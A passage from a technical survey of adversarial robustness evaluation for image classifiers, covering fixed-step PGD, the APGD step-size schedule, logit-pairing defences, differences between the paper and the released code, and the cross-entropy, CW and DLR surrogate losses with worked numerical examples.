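The experiment supports only a weaker claim. If none of 100,000 random starts reaches a higher peak, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 would reach one. All the runs also used the same update rule, so they may agree only because they share a limitation. Croce and Hein found evidence of such a limitation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by Mądry and his co-authors, APGD, which changes its step size during the run, reached a higher average loss than PGD with momentum did at any of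 seven fixed step sizes.

The loss doesn't fully determine the label. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 guarantees an error, because the correct class has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. A cross-entropy below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees a correct answer. Between these values either outcome is possible, so a hundred thousand similar losses in this range would not show whether any run had changed the label.

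Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, makes a related claim about two adversarially trained networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. PGD at ε = 0.1 raised their mean losses to similar final values, 0.39 and 0.44, yet their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.4% and 68.2%. This evidence is weak because the losses and accuracies come from attacks with different ε. At ε = 0.1, the networks' robust accuracies were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%.

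A public contest tested the conjecture more directly. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited other researchers to attack an adversarially trained MNIST network, and later released its weights. A single run of 100-step PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 restarts reduced it to 89.62%. A gradient-based attack on the difference between two logits reached 88.85% in 2018, and PGD with a different way of choosing starting points reached 88.13% in 2020. The best entry, from 2021, reached 88.00%, so it fooled the network on 162 more of the 10,000 images than PGD with 50 restarts did.

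Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients, also beat PGD on the same MNIST network, leaving 88.56% accuracy in Croce and Hein's evaluation. A single run of APGD on the cross-entropy left 90.57%, and five restarts lowered this only to 89.40%. According to Carlini and colleagues, a white-box attack that does worse than a gradient-free one is strong evidence of gradient masking. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and his co-authors, APGD was the stronger attack, leaving 44.8% accuracy compared with 53.1% for Square Attack. The conjecture is therefore a fair approximation for the CIFAR-10 network and wrong by one or two points for the MNIST one.

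### Logit pairing

For some other networks the error is far larger. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing matches each image with its attacked version, and clean logit pairing uses pairs of unaltered images. A third variant, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. The paper reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

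Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three methods with PGD over a wide range of step sizes and numbers of steps, then added restarts. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, with step sizes converted to the 0–1 scale.

| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, one run | 200 steps of 0.2, one run | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 restarts |
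|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training and adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Logit squeezing, which needs no adversarial training, looks like a substantial defence under the usual 40 steps of size 0.01, but the strongest settings defeat it almost completely. The settings also change the order of the last two rows. Adding logit pairing to adversarial training appears to gain 1.4 points under the default attack but to lose 2.3 under the strongest one.

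Plots of the loss around individual images suggest why. The networks trained with logit pairing or squeezing can have many small local maxima, and short steps tend to get stuck on the nearest one. A step of 0.2, two-thirds of the budget, can jump over them. On the clean-pairing network, only a small share of the 10,000 starts for some images reached the loss of 2.30 that guarantees an error. The narrow distributions that Mądry and his co-authors saw are thus a property of particular networks, and a defence can make the distributions wider without removing the adversarial examples.

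SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, reduced the logit-squeezing network's accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% under default PGD. Running it would have shown that default PGD overestimated the network's robustness.

The results on CIFAR-10, with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, follow the same pattern. Accuracy with logit squeezing was 27.0% against the default attack of 10 steps of size 2, 7.0% against 400 steps of size 4, and 1.7% when 100 restarts were added. The default attack also overstated the robustness of an adversarially trained network, whose accuracy fell from 16.0% to 7.6% and then 6.7% under the same stronger attacks. Ten steps of size 2 can move a pixel value by at most 20, but the allowed interval is 32 wide.

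The accuracy of the network Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, dropped from 31.8% to 3.6% against targeted PGD under the stronger settings. Mosbach and colleagues also cite earlier work by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, who reduced the accuracy of a network trained with adversarial logit pairing on the full ImageNet to 0.6%. Adversarial logit pairing did better on MNIST, where it kept 88.9% accuracy against the strongest attack even without adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether this was real robustness or only a loss surface that was harder to search.

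### Momentum and the plateau

Momentum is a common addition to PGD that makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. In the form given by *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the attack keeps a running sum

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\|_1}$$

and moves each pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of g^{t+1}. The constant μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. Suppose that the normalised gradient for one pixel value alternates between 3 and −1. Plain PGD moves the value up and down and makes no progress. With μ = 1 the running sum is 3, 2, 5 and 4 over the first four steps, so the value rises each time.

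Croce and Hein use another version of momentum, which adds three-quarters of the new step to a quarter of the previous movement. It made PGD less sensitive to steps that were too large. On Mądry et al.'s adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, momentum lowered the measured accuracy from 46.5% to 45.0% at α = 2ε but made almost no difference at α = ε/4. On average over the 43 networks, momentum with α = ε/4 was the strongest of the fixed-step versions they tried.

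The main problem with a fixed step size is that the loss plateaus at too low a value, and momentum doesn't solve it. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps, with and without momentum, at seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. They attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained by Mądry and his co-authors and networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. In most runs the loss levelled off after a few steps, at a lower value than APGD reached. Very small steps delayed the plateau, since a step of ε/100 needs 200 iterations to cross the interval of width 2ε, but they did not lead to better results.

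The sign step doesn't shrink near a maximum, so extra steps only move the attack back and forth around it. An attack with 1,000 steps may therefore be hardly stronger than one with 100, and the number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. A flat loss curve can mean either that the attack has found a maximum or that its step size keeps it from getting any closer.

### Settings in current use

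Papers from 2026 still use short PGD runs, but some models need much longer ones. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier on top, on 994 ImageNet images. They used an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10, with five restarts for each. Of the images that the vision transformer ViT-B/16 classified correctly before the attack, it still classified 60.1% correctly after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. Between 10 and 200 steps, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points for 17 of the 42 encoders, but by only 2 for DINO ViT-S/16, another vision transformer.

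Distance doesn't explain these losses, because ten steps of ε/4 are enough to cross the ball. The result also differs from Croce and Hein's plateau, which they measured on networks trained to be robust. The encoders' scores after 10 steps had no correlation with their later losses, but another measure from the 10-step attack did. Huang and colleagues measured how much more the 10-step attack reduced the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class than a single full-size step did, relative to the reduction that the gradient predicted. An encoder's median on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its later loss. The 11 encoders with the highest medians were all among the 17 that lost at least 20 points, whereas choosing 11 by their 10-step scores found only 5 of the 17. Even 200 steps were not always enough. In a follow-up on five encoders, 500 steps broke 27.9% of the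 surviving images in the most fragile group. The main reason for stopping early is computing time, as the 200-step attack took 41 GPU-hours and the 10-step attack about 2.

Durgule used 20 steps of ε/4 with three restarts, and concluded that 20 steps were enough because the loss levelled off before the last step. That inference is unsafe because the loss in fixed-step PGD can plateau below its maximum. Durgule did not try another step size and left AutoAttack to future work.

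*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 and 100 steps of size ε/10 in its main PGD tests, with ε = 8/255. Twenty such steps are just enough to cross the allowed interval from −ε to +ε. A CIFAR-10 network with the paper's defence, a module that rescales internal activations, had 58.7% accuracy after 20 steps and 57.0% after 100. Without the module, the same network had 49.1% and 47.5%, so the gain was about 9.5 points in both tests. Under AutoAttack, the gain was only 3 points, from 44.3% to 47.3%. The 100-step test used five times as many steps but did not test a different step size or loss. Another attack in the paper, with only 30 steps and a different loss, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 52.3%.

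## How APGD adjusts its step size

No fixed step size suits every network, so Croce and Hein's APGD starts with a step size equal to the width of the allowed interval and halves it when the loss stops increasing enough.

APGD adjusts its step size to avoid the early plateau of fixed-step PGD and to account for the number of iterations available and the trend in the loss. PGD uses the same step size whether the user allows 20 iterations or 2,000, and whether the loss is climbing or jumping up and down.

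### The algorithm

The pseudocode below shows the ℓ∞ version of APGD. In it, Π projects a point onto the allowed region, and T is the number of iterations. The ℓ2 version uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign.

```
Inputs: starting point x⁰, loss L, budget ε, number of iterations T

 1  α ← 2ε
 2  x¹ ← Π( x⁰ + α · sign ∇L(x⁰) )
 3  x_best ← whichever of x⁰ and x¹ has the higher loss
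 4  for t = 1, …, T − 1:
 5      z ← Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇L(xᵗ) )
 6      xᵗ⁺¹ ← Π( xᵗ + 0.75 (z − xᵗ) + 0.25 (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )
 7      if L(xᵗ⁺¹) > L(x_best):  x_best ← xᵗ⁺¹
 8      if t is a checkpoint, and either
            fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L, or
            α and L(x_best) are both the same as at the last checkpoint:
 9          α ← α / 2;   xᵗ⁺¹ ← x_best
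10  return x_best
```

The checkpoints are iteration numbers that depend only on T. Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD, so adjusting the step size adds almost no computation.

### Momentum and two projections

Line 5 is an ordinary PGD step, and line 6 adds the momentum described earlier. Croce and Hein include momentum because the early steps are so long that each would otherwise wipe out the effect of the previous ones.

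Roughly speaking, momentum slows the search only where the gradient keeps changing sign. If the gradient for a pixel value keeps the same sign, and the value is far from its limits, the size of the movement per step, d, settles where d = 0.75α + 0.25d, so d = α. If the sign alternates, d settles where d = 0.75α − 0.25d, so d = 0.6α.

A short example shows what the projections do. Let ε be 8/255, so that the first steps have size 16/255, and let a pixel value start at its original value. Suppose that the first four gradients have the signs +, −, − and +. In units of 1/255, plain PGD with this step size would change the value by 8, −8, −8 and 8, always one end of the interval or the other. APGD moves as follows:

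- Step 1 has no earlier movement to draw on, so it goes to 8, as in PGD.
- Step 2 has a projected gradient step that leads to −8, a movement of −16. The new value is 8 − 12 + 2 = −2.
- Step 3 would lead to −18 without projection. Line 5 shortens this to −8, a movement of −6, and line 6 gives −2 − 4.5 − 2.5 = −9. The projection in line 6 returns the value to −8.
- Step 4 leads to 8, a movement of 16, and the new value is −8 + 12 − 1.5 = 2.5.

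The projection in line 5 prevents a step that lies mostly outside the budget from outweighing the momentum term. Line 6 projects again because the momentum can push the image back out. Even with its longest steps, APGD also reaches points in the interior of the allowed region, unlike PGD with steps of 2ε.

### When the step size halves

At each checkpoint, APGD counts how many steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. If fewer than 75% did, it halves the step size. Steps that are too long carry the image back and forth across a peak in the loss, so at most about half of them raise it. In the earlier one-pixel FGSM example, steps of 2/255 alternated between two points with equal loss on either side of the peak, so no step raised the loss. After the step size is halved to 1/255, a single gradient step reaches the peak.

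The 75% rule can miss a slow cycle. Suppose the loss climbs from 2.0 to 2.4 in four equal steps, drops back to 2.0 on the fifth and then repeats the pattern. Four steps in five raise the loss, so the rule would never halve the step size, even though the best loss stays at 2.4 after the fourth step. The other condition in line 8 covers this case by halving the step size if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. After a halving, this condition cannot apply at the next checkpoint, so it leaves the new step size in place for at least one full period.

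Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also goes back to the point with the highest loss so far. Shorter steps confine the search to a smaller neighbourhood, and a step of 16/255 may have just moved the image to a poor place to continue from. PGD implementations often record the best point too, but only to output it at the end.

### A run of 100 iterations

Croce and Hein place checkpoint j at iteration ⌈p_j T⌉, that is, p_j T rounded up. Here p_j is the combined length of the first j periods between checkpoints. With q_j as the length of period j, measured as a share of the run,

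$$p_j = q_1 + \dots + q_j,\qquad q_1 = 0.22,\qquad q_{j+1} = \max(0.06,\ q_j - 0.03).$$

The first period takes up 22% of the run. Each later period is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. For a run of T = 100 iterations, the periods last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations, so the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

The table shows the step size at ε = 8/255 during a run in which APGD halves it at every checkpoint. The last column shows how many steps in each period must raise the loss to satisfy the 75% rule.

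| Iterations | Step size, in units of 1/255 | Rises needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 16 | 17 of 22 |
| 23–41 | 8 | 15 of 19 |
| 42–57 | 4 | 12 of 16 |
| 58–70 | 2 | 10 of 13 |
| 71–80 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| 81–87 | 0.5 | 6 of 7 |
| 88–93 | 0.25 | 5 of 6 |
| 94–99 | 0.125 | 5 of 6 |
| 100 | 0.0625 | – |

The halving at iteration 99 comes too late to matter, because at most one step follows it, and that step is only a sixteenth of 1/255. From iteration 81 on, the steps are already smaller than 1/255, the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

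Even in this run, which shrinks the steps as fast as the rules allow, the first 57 iterations use steps of at least 4/255, so four steps are enough to cross the whole interval of 16/255. Croce and Hein wanted a long exploratory phase because random restarts help ordinary PGD so much, which suggests that a wide search is worth the time. They made the later periods shorter because small steps raise the loss more often but by less. If the loss instead keeps rising and reaching new highs, the step size stays at 16/255 to the end.

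### Longer runs

A larger T spaces the checkpoints further apart without adding more. With 1,000 iterations, they fall at 220, 410, 570, 700, 800, 870, 930 and 990. The smallest step size used for a full period is ε/64 in both cases, so APGD spends the additional iterations searching longer at each step size.

As a result, the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. At iteration 100, the longer run is still taking steps of 2ε, while the shorter one has finished. Croce and Hein ran APGD with 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks where fixed-step PGD had plateaued. With more iterations, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

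APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at every iteration count and almost always left a lower robust accuracy. PGD without momentum reached much lower losses on MNIST than PGD with momentum, but otherwise behaved much like it.

### Comparison with fixed step sizes

Croce and Hein also ran APGD on the 43 networks from their test of step sizes, again with 100 iterations and five restarts. They compared it with six versions of PGD, which used the three step sizes with and without momentum. They ran the comparison with each of three surrogate losses: cross-entropy; the CW loss, which is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class; and the DLR loss, which rescales that difference.

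The table shows the number of networks on which APGD did at least as well as the best of the six PGD versions, and the average robust accuracy over all 43 networks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | APGD at least as good | PGD, momentum, ε/4 | PGD, momentum, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.70% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 50.25% | 49.46% |
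| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 49.47% | 48.53% |

Croce and Hein compare APGD against PGD with momentum at a step size of ε/4 because that version gave the lowest accuracy on the most networks. They also describe it as slightly better on average, but the mean accuracy across their results for individual networks is lower at 2ε with all three losses. APGD's advantage over the 2ε version is less than one percentage point throughout.

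With cross-entropy, the advantage is also uneven across networks. APGD lowered average robust accuracy by 0.84 points compared with momentum at ε/4, and about 70% of this came from six networks. On all six, AutoAttack later found far lower robust accuracy than either attack, so their defences were interfering with the search. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and his co-authors, APGD lowered accuracy only from 44.81% to 44.56%, which is 25 more misclassified images out of 10,000. APGD's median gain over the best of the six PGD versions on each network was 0.13 points.

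That last comparison puts APGD at a disadvantage, because finding the best of six versions takes six times the computation. APGD's practical benefit is clearer on the four networks in the earlier table of step sizes. The table below compares the best and worst of the three step sizes, without momentum, to APGD on cross-entropy.

| Defence | Best fixed step | Worst fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
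| Adversarial training | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.6% |
| Feature scattering | 57.3% | 67.4% | 62.0% |
| Restricted hidden space | 4.4% | 17.0% | 4.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.9% | 9.7% | 1.9% |

Without any tuning, APGD matched, slightly beat, or came within 0.1 points of the best fixed step on three of the four networks, and on 37 of the 43 networks in the full test.

The choice matters much less under ℓ2 budgets. On each of five CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.5, all seven attacks on cross-entropy gave results within about 0.2 points of one another.

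All these experiments compare APGD against attacks with fixed step sizes, so they don't show how much of its advantage comes from reacting to the loss. A schedule that shrank the steps at set times might do nearly as well.

### Where fixed steps did better

With cross-entropy, a fixed step size beat APGD on 11 networks, but on five of these the difference was under 0.1 points. On the other six, the difference ranged from 2.2 to 6.8 points, and the strongest attack was always plain PGD with steps of 2ε. These six networks used feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial learning, bilateral adversarial training (two networks) and a kernel-based defence for MNIST.

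Croce and Hein suggest that such defences make the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient-based search, so jumping between corners works better. APGD loses these jumps by adding momentum and shortening its steps. Momentum seems to account for most of the difference between plain PGD and APGD on five of the six networks. On the feature-scattering network, for example, plain PGD with steps of 2ε left 57.3% accuracy, the same attack with momentum left 61.2%, and APGD left 62.0%. On the sixth, the MNIST network, momentum made almost no difference, but accuracy was 20.2% under plain PGD and 23.8% under APGD.

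PGD at 2ε came closer than APGD to the true robustness of these networks, but both estimates were far off. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 17 to 34 points lower than under even the best fixed-step attack. A better step-size rule cannot fix an attack whose gradients point the wrong way, and changing the loss helped more. On the feature-scattering network, plain PGD with steps of 2ε reduced accuracy to 46.6% when it maximised the DLR loss instead of cross-entropy.

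### What "parameter-free" means

APGD has a step size and at least six constants that control it: the starting value of 2ε, the momentum weight of 0.75, the 75% threshold, and the three numbers 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 that set the checkpoints. Croce and Hein's term "parameter-free" is therefore loose, as is the description "step size-free version of PGD" in Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack*, a catalogue page that carries their documentation. Croce and Hein chose the constants once and kept them for every dataset, network and norm in their 2020 evaluation.

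Fixing the constants takes the choice away from the person running the test. This matters because researchers usually evaluate their own defences and have little incentive to keep looking for the step size that breaks them. Fixed settings also make results from different papers easier to compare. But the constants are not optimal for every network, as the six networks above show.

The user still chooses the norm, ε, the loss, the number of iterations and the number of restarts. A reported figure for robust accuracy under APGD is therefore incomplete without these settings. For example, Torchattacks runs APGD for 10 iterations by default, while the original experiments on the 43 networks used 100.

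### The paper and the released code

Croce and Hein also released a PyTorch implementation. A copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *apgd eval*, follows the same scheme but differs from the published description in several details. IRT SystemX's *advertrain.dependencies package*, which credits its version to Croce and Hein's repository, lists the same defaults of 100 iterations and a threshold of 0.75.

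Some differences between the paper and the code hardly matter in a run of 100 iterations. At iteration 22, the pseudocode checks the step size after the 23rd step, while the code checks it after the 22nd. The code also halves the step size when exactly 75% of the steps raised the loss, whereas the paper requires fewer than 75%. With 100 iterations, exactly 75% is possible only in the third period, when 12 of 16 steps raise the loss.

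At the first checkpoint, the code skips the test for an unchanged best loss. This matters only if the loss drops sharply at the start and then climbs on most steps without returning to its initial value.

Another departure looks like a programming error. To decide whether the first step raised the loss, the code should compare the new loss with the loss at the starting point, but it uses an entry that has not been filled yet and is still zero. Cross-entropy is positive, so the first step almost always counts as a rise. The DLR loss is zero or negative while the image is still correctly classified, so in that case the first step never counts as a rise. With either loss, the error affects one comparison in 22.

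Rounding matters more in short runs. The paper rounds the position of each checkpoint, but the code rounds the periods between checkpoints down to whole numbers, with a minimum of 1. At 100 iterations, both give the same schedule. At 50 iterations, the paper's formula gives eight checkpoints, while the code gives five, at 11, 21, 30, 38 and 45. At 10 iterations, the code checks after the second step and every step after that.

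The program keeps a separate step size for each image in a batch, so one image's step size may still be 16/255 when another's has fallen to 1/255. It also stores the gradient at each image's best point, so returning to that point requires no extra pass through the network.

Both the code and the pseudocode keep the momentum term when APGD returns to the best point. The next step therefore adds a quarter of the difference between the best point and the point before the last step. If the two are far apart, this can move a pixel value by up to 4/255 when ε = 8/255, which is many times the step size late in the run.

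### APGD inside adversarial training

Some researchers now use APGD to train networks as well as to test them. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it for the inner maximisation in adversarial training while comparing methods of updating a network's weights. Training repeats the attack for every batch, so they limited it to 10 iterations on CIFAR-10 and, on ImageNet, to 10 for ℓ∞ and 15 for ℓ1.

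Ten iterations give the step-size schedule little time to work. Croce and Hein's comparison with fixed step sizes used at least 25 iterations per run. With the rounding in the released code, a ten-iteration ℓ∞ attack at ε = 8/255 takes two steps of 16/255 and may then halve the step size before each of the remaining eight. If it does, those eight steps cover only about 16/255 in total, half of it in the first step. Even if APGD is the stronger attack at 100 iterations, it may not produce better training images than ordinary PGD when both run for ten.

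Adversarial training also needs the attack to return the point with the highest loss, which the released code does only if the user sets the `best_loss` option. By default, the code returns the latest misclassified version of the image it found, or the original image if it found none.

The standard call to APGD in Torchattacks leaves this option off. A training program that used this call would receive unaltered images whenever the attack failed or the network had already misclassified the original image. As the network became more robust, it would train on attacked images less often.

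## The loss function the attack maximises

A good step size helps little if the loss gives a gradient that points the wrong way. The attacker wants the model to misclassify the image. As a function of the image, this error is 0 wherever the model's label is correct and 1 everywhere else, so its gradient is zero at almost every point and gives no direction to move in. PGD and APGD therefore maximise a surrogate loss, which changes gradually with the image and tends to be higher where the model is wrong.

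As the three-class example for PGD showed, the point with the highest cross-entropy can still be classified correctly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with a two-dimensional input. The perturbation (0, 0.8) maximises the cross-entropy but leaves the label correct. Another perturbation of the same ℓ2 length, about (0.57, 0.57), maximises the lead of a wrong class over the correct one and changes the label. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, which can be lowest where several wrong classes split the remaining probability and none is more probable than the correct class.

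### Four losses

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

In words, it is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the logit of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k \;-\; (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y .$$

A step along this gradient raises the logit of each wrong class with a weight equal to that class's probability, and lowers the logit of the correct class with a weight equal to the total probability of the wrong classes.

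The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, compares only two logits:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i .$$

The margin loss is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class, so it measures how close the image is to being misclassified.

Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss, together with APGD. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z_{π₁}, z_{π₂} and so on, it is

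$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x,y)}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

The numerator is the CW loss, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. While the classifier's prediction is correct, the loss lies between −1 and 0. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally.

The targeted version aims at a chosen wrong class t:

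$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})} .$$

The targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss subtracts the logit of the correct class from the logit of the target class t, then divides the result by the gap between the highest logit and the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that the CW and DLR losses are negative when the classifier's prediction is correct and zero or positive when it is wrong. Cross-entropy has no fixed threshold that separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

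Suppose a model with four classes outputs logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for an image whose correct class is the first. The table shows the value of each loss and how strongly its gradient raises or lowers each logit.

| Loss | Value | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | −0.138 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| CW | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
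| Targeted DLR, class 2 | −0.444 | −0.123 | 0.222 | −0.049 | −0.049 |

The DLR value is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and the targeted value is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0.5) ≈ −0.444. Maximising cross-entropy raises the logits of all the wrong classes, mostly class 2. Maximising the DLR loss raises the logit of class 2 but lowers that of class 3, because a lower third logit enlarges the denominator and brings the ratio closer to zero. Croce and Hein chose this denominator to favour images where the top two classes are close together and the third is well behind, since the label is then about to change.

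### Why DLR needs at least three classes

A model with two classes has no third logit to put in the denominator. If the second logit were used instead, the numerator and denominator would be equal in size. The loss would then be −1 for every correctly classified image and 1 for every misclassified one, so it would have no useful gradient.

The targeted loss needs a fourth class for a similar reason. If it used the ordinary DLR denominator and the target were the third-ranked class, the loss with the logits above would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1, and it would stay at −1 as long as the ranking did not change. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator avoids this. The loss for class 3 is then −4/4.5, or about −0.889, and it changes as the logits move.

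In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), Kamal, Eada and colleagues attacked models that classify ballot bubbles as blank or filled, a two-class problem. APGD on cross-entropy fell short even at their largest budget, so they used the DLR loss without its denominator, which is the CW loss. With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^m), where m is the CW loss. Cross-entropy therefore increases with the CW loss, and in exact arithmetic APGD would take the same steps on both. The difference they saw probably came from rounding.

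### Large logits and vanishing gradients

Multiplying every logit by 10 or 100 doesn't change the predicted class, so the model keeps the same adversarial examples. However, this scaling can make an attack that maximises cross-entropy fail to find them.

With logits of 50 for the correct class and 30, 10 and 0 for the others, class 2 has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The correct class's probability is 1 minus roughly that amount, but 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so it rounds to exactly 1. Its weight in the gradient, −(1 − p_y), is then zero. The sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so the tiny weight on class 2 is enough to move the image. But the attack now raises the logit of class 2 even when this also raises the correct class's logit. The computed loss is also exactly zero before and after most steps, so APGD's step-size rule has no measure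 of whether a step helped.

With logits of 500, 300, 100 and 0, the probability of class 2 is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. All the weights therefore round to zero, and so does the gradient. The sign of the gradient is then also zero, so the attack never changes the image. The DLR loss is −0.5 in all three cases.

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) reports that the gradient vanishes completely when the gap between the two highest logits reaches about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit.

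The CW loss changes with the scale of the logits, from −2 to −20 and −200 in this example, but its gradient grows in proportion and keeps its sign. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could still break an attack that uses this loss, for instance by making the logits so small that their gradients underflow.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence, a CIFAR-10 network that Matan Atzmon and colleagues trained in 2019. Yu and Xu later measured gaps in the thousands between its two highest logits. Croce and Hein divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and for each divisor ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy against 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits did not change any label, but it gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

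On the full test set, the Atzmon network classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 79.67% under APGD-CE and to 41.16% under APGD-T, which maximises the targeted DLR loss. No choice of step size could have closed this gap. In the comparison of PGD and APGD on 43 networks, all seven attacks that maximised cross-entropy left this network with exactly 78.94% accuracy, as expected if the gradients were zero and only the random starting points caused errors. Its developers had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, so they had not relied on an attack that failed this way.

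The largest difference between the two APGD versions was on a 2020 CIFAR-10 network by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, who had trained it with a loss other than cross-entropy. Its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD-CE and 0.00% under APGD-T. In the comparison on 43 networks, its accuracy stayed above 85% under every attack that maximised cross-entropy and fell below 2% under every attack that maximised the CW loss. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack.

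Cross-entropy is still the better choice for some models. Maximising it keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the predicted label has changed. This helps against randomised defences, where an image near the decision boundary may get a different label on the next run. In all nine settings where Croce and Hein tested such defences, APGD-CE reduced accuracy more than APGD with the untargeted DLR loss.

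### One target class at a time

An untargeted margin loss, such as the CW loss, uses the wrong class that currently scores highest, which may not be the one that the attack can raise above the correct class. Suppose that the attacker can change a single pixel value by δ, between −1 and 1. Class A trails the correct class by 0.9 − 0.8δ, and class B trails it by 0.9 + δ. At δ = 1, class A is still 0.1 behind the correct class, but at δ = −1, class B is 0.1 ahead of it. From any start above zero, class A scores higher than class B, so an attack that maximises the CW loss moves to δ = 1 and stays there. That attack succeeds from only half of the starting points, while one that targets class B succeeds from all of them.

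*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses an example of this kind to motivate the MultiTargeted attack, which runs PGD once for each wrong class t to maximise the logit difference z_t − z_y. The paper proves that if the logits are linear functions of the image throughout the allowed region, one run per wrong class always finds the best perturbation, because each logit difference is then linear and has no false peaks. The CW loss is the maximum of these differences, so it can have a separate peak for each class, and which peak the attack reaches depends on the starting point.

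In a test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input value, two targeted runs found an adversarial example whenever one existed. Two untargeted runs from random starting points succeeded in 96.2% of those cases, and in 92.4% when an attack could produce only one of the two wrong classes. Attacks on robust classifiers tend to be able to produce few wrong classes, so targeted attacks should have the greatest advantage on them.

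Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of APGD on the untargeted DLR loss with nine runs on the targeted version of that loss, one for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. The table shows robust accuracy for five of the networks.

| Network | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible adversarial learning, CIFAR-10 | 48.41% | 35.93% |
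| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 48.96% | 37.29% |
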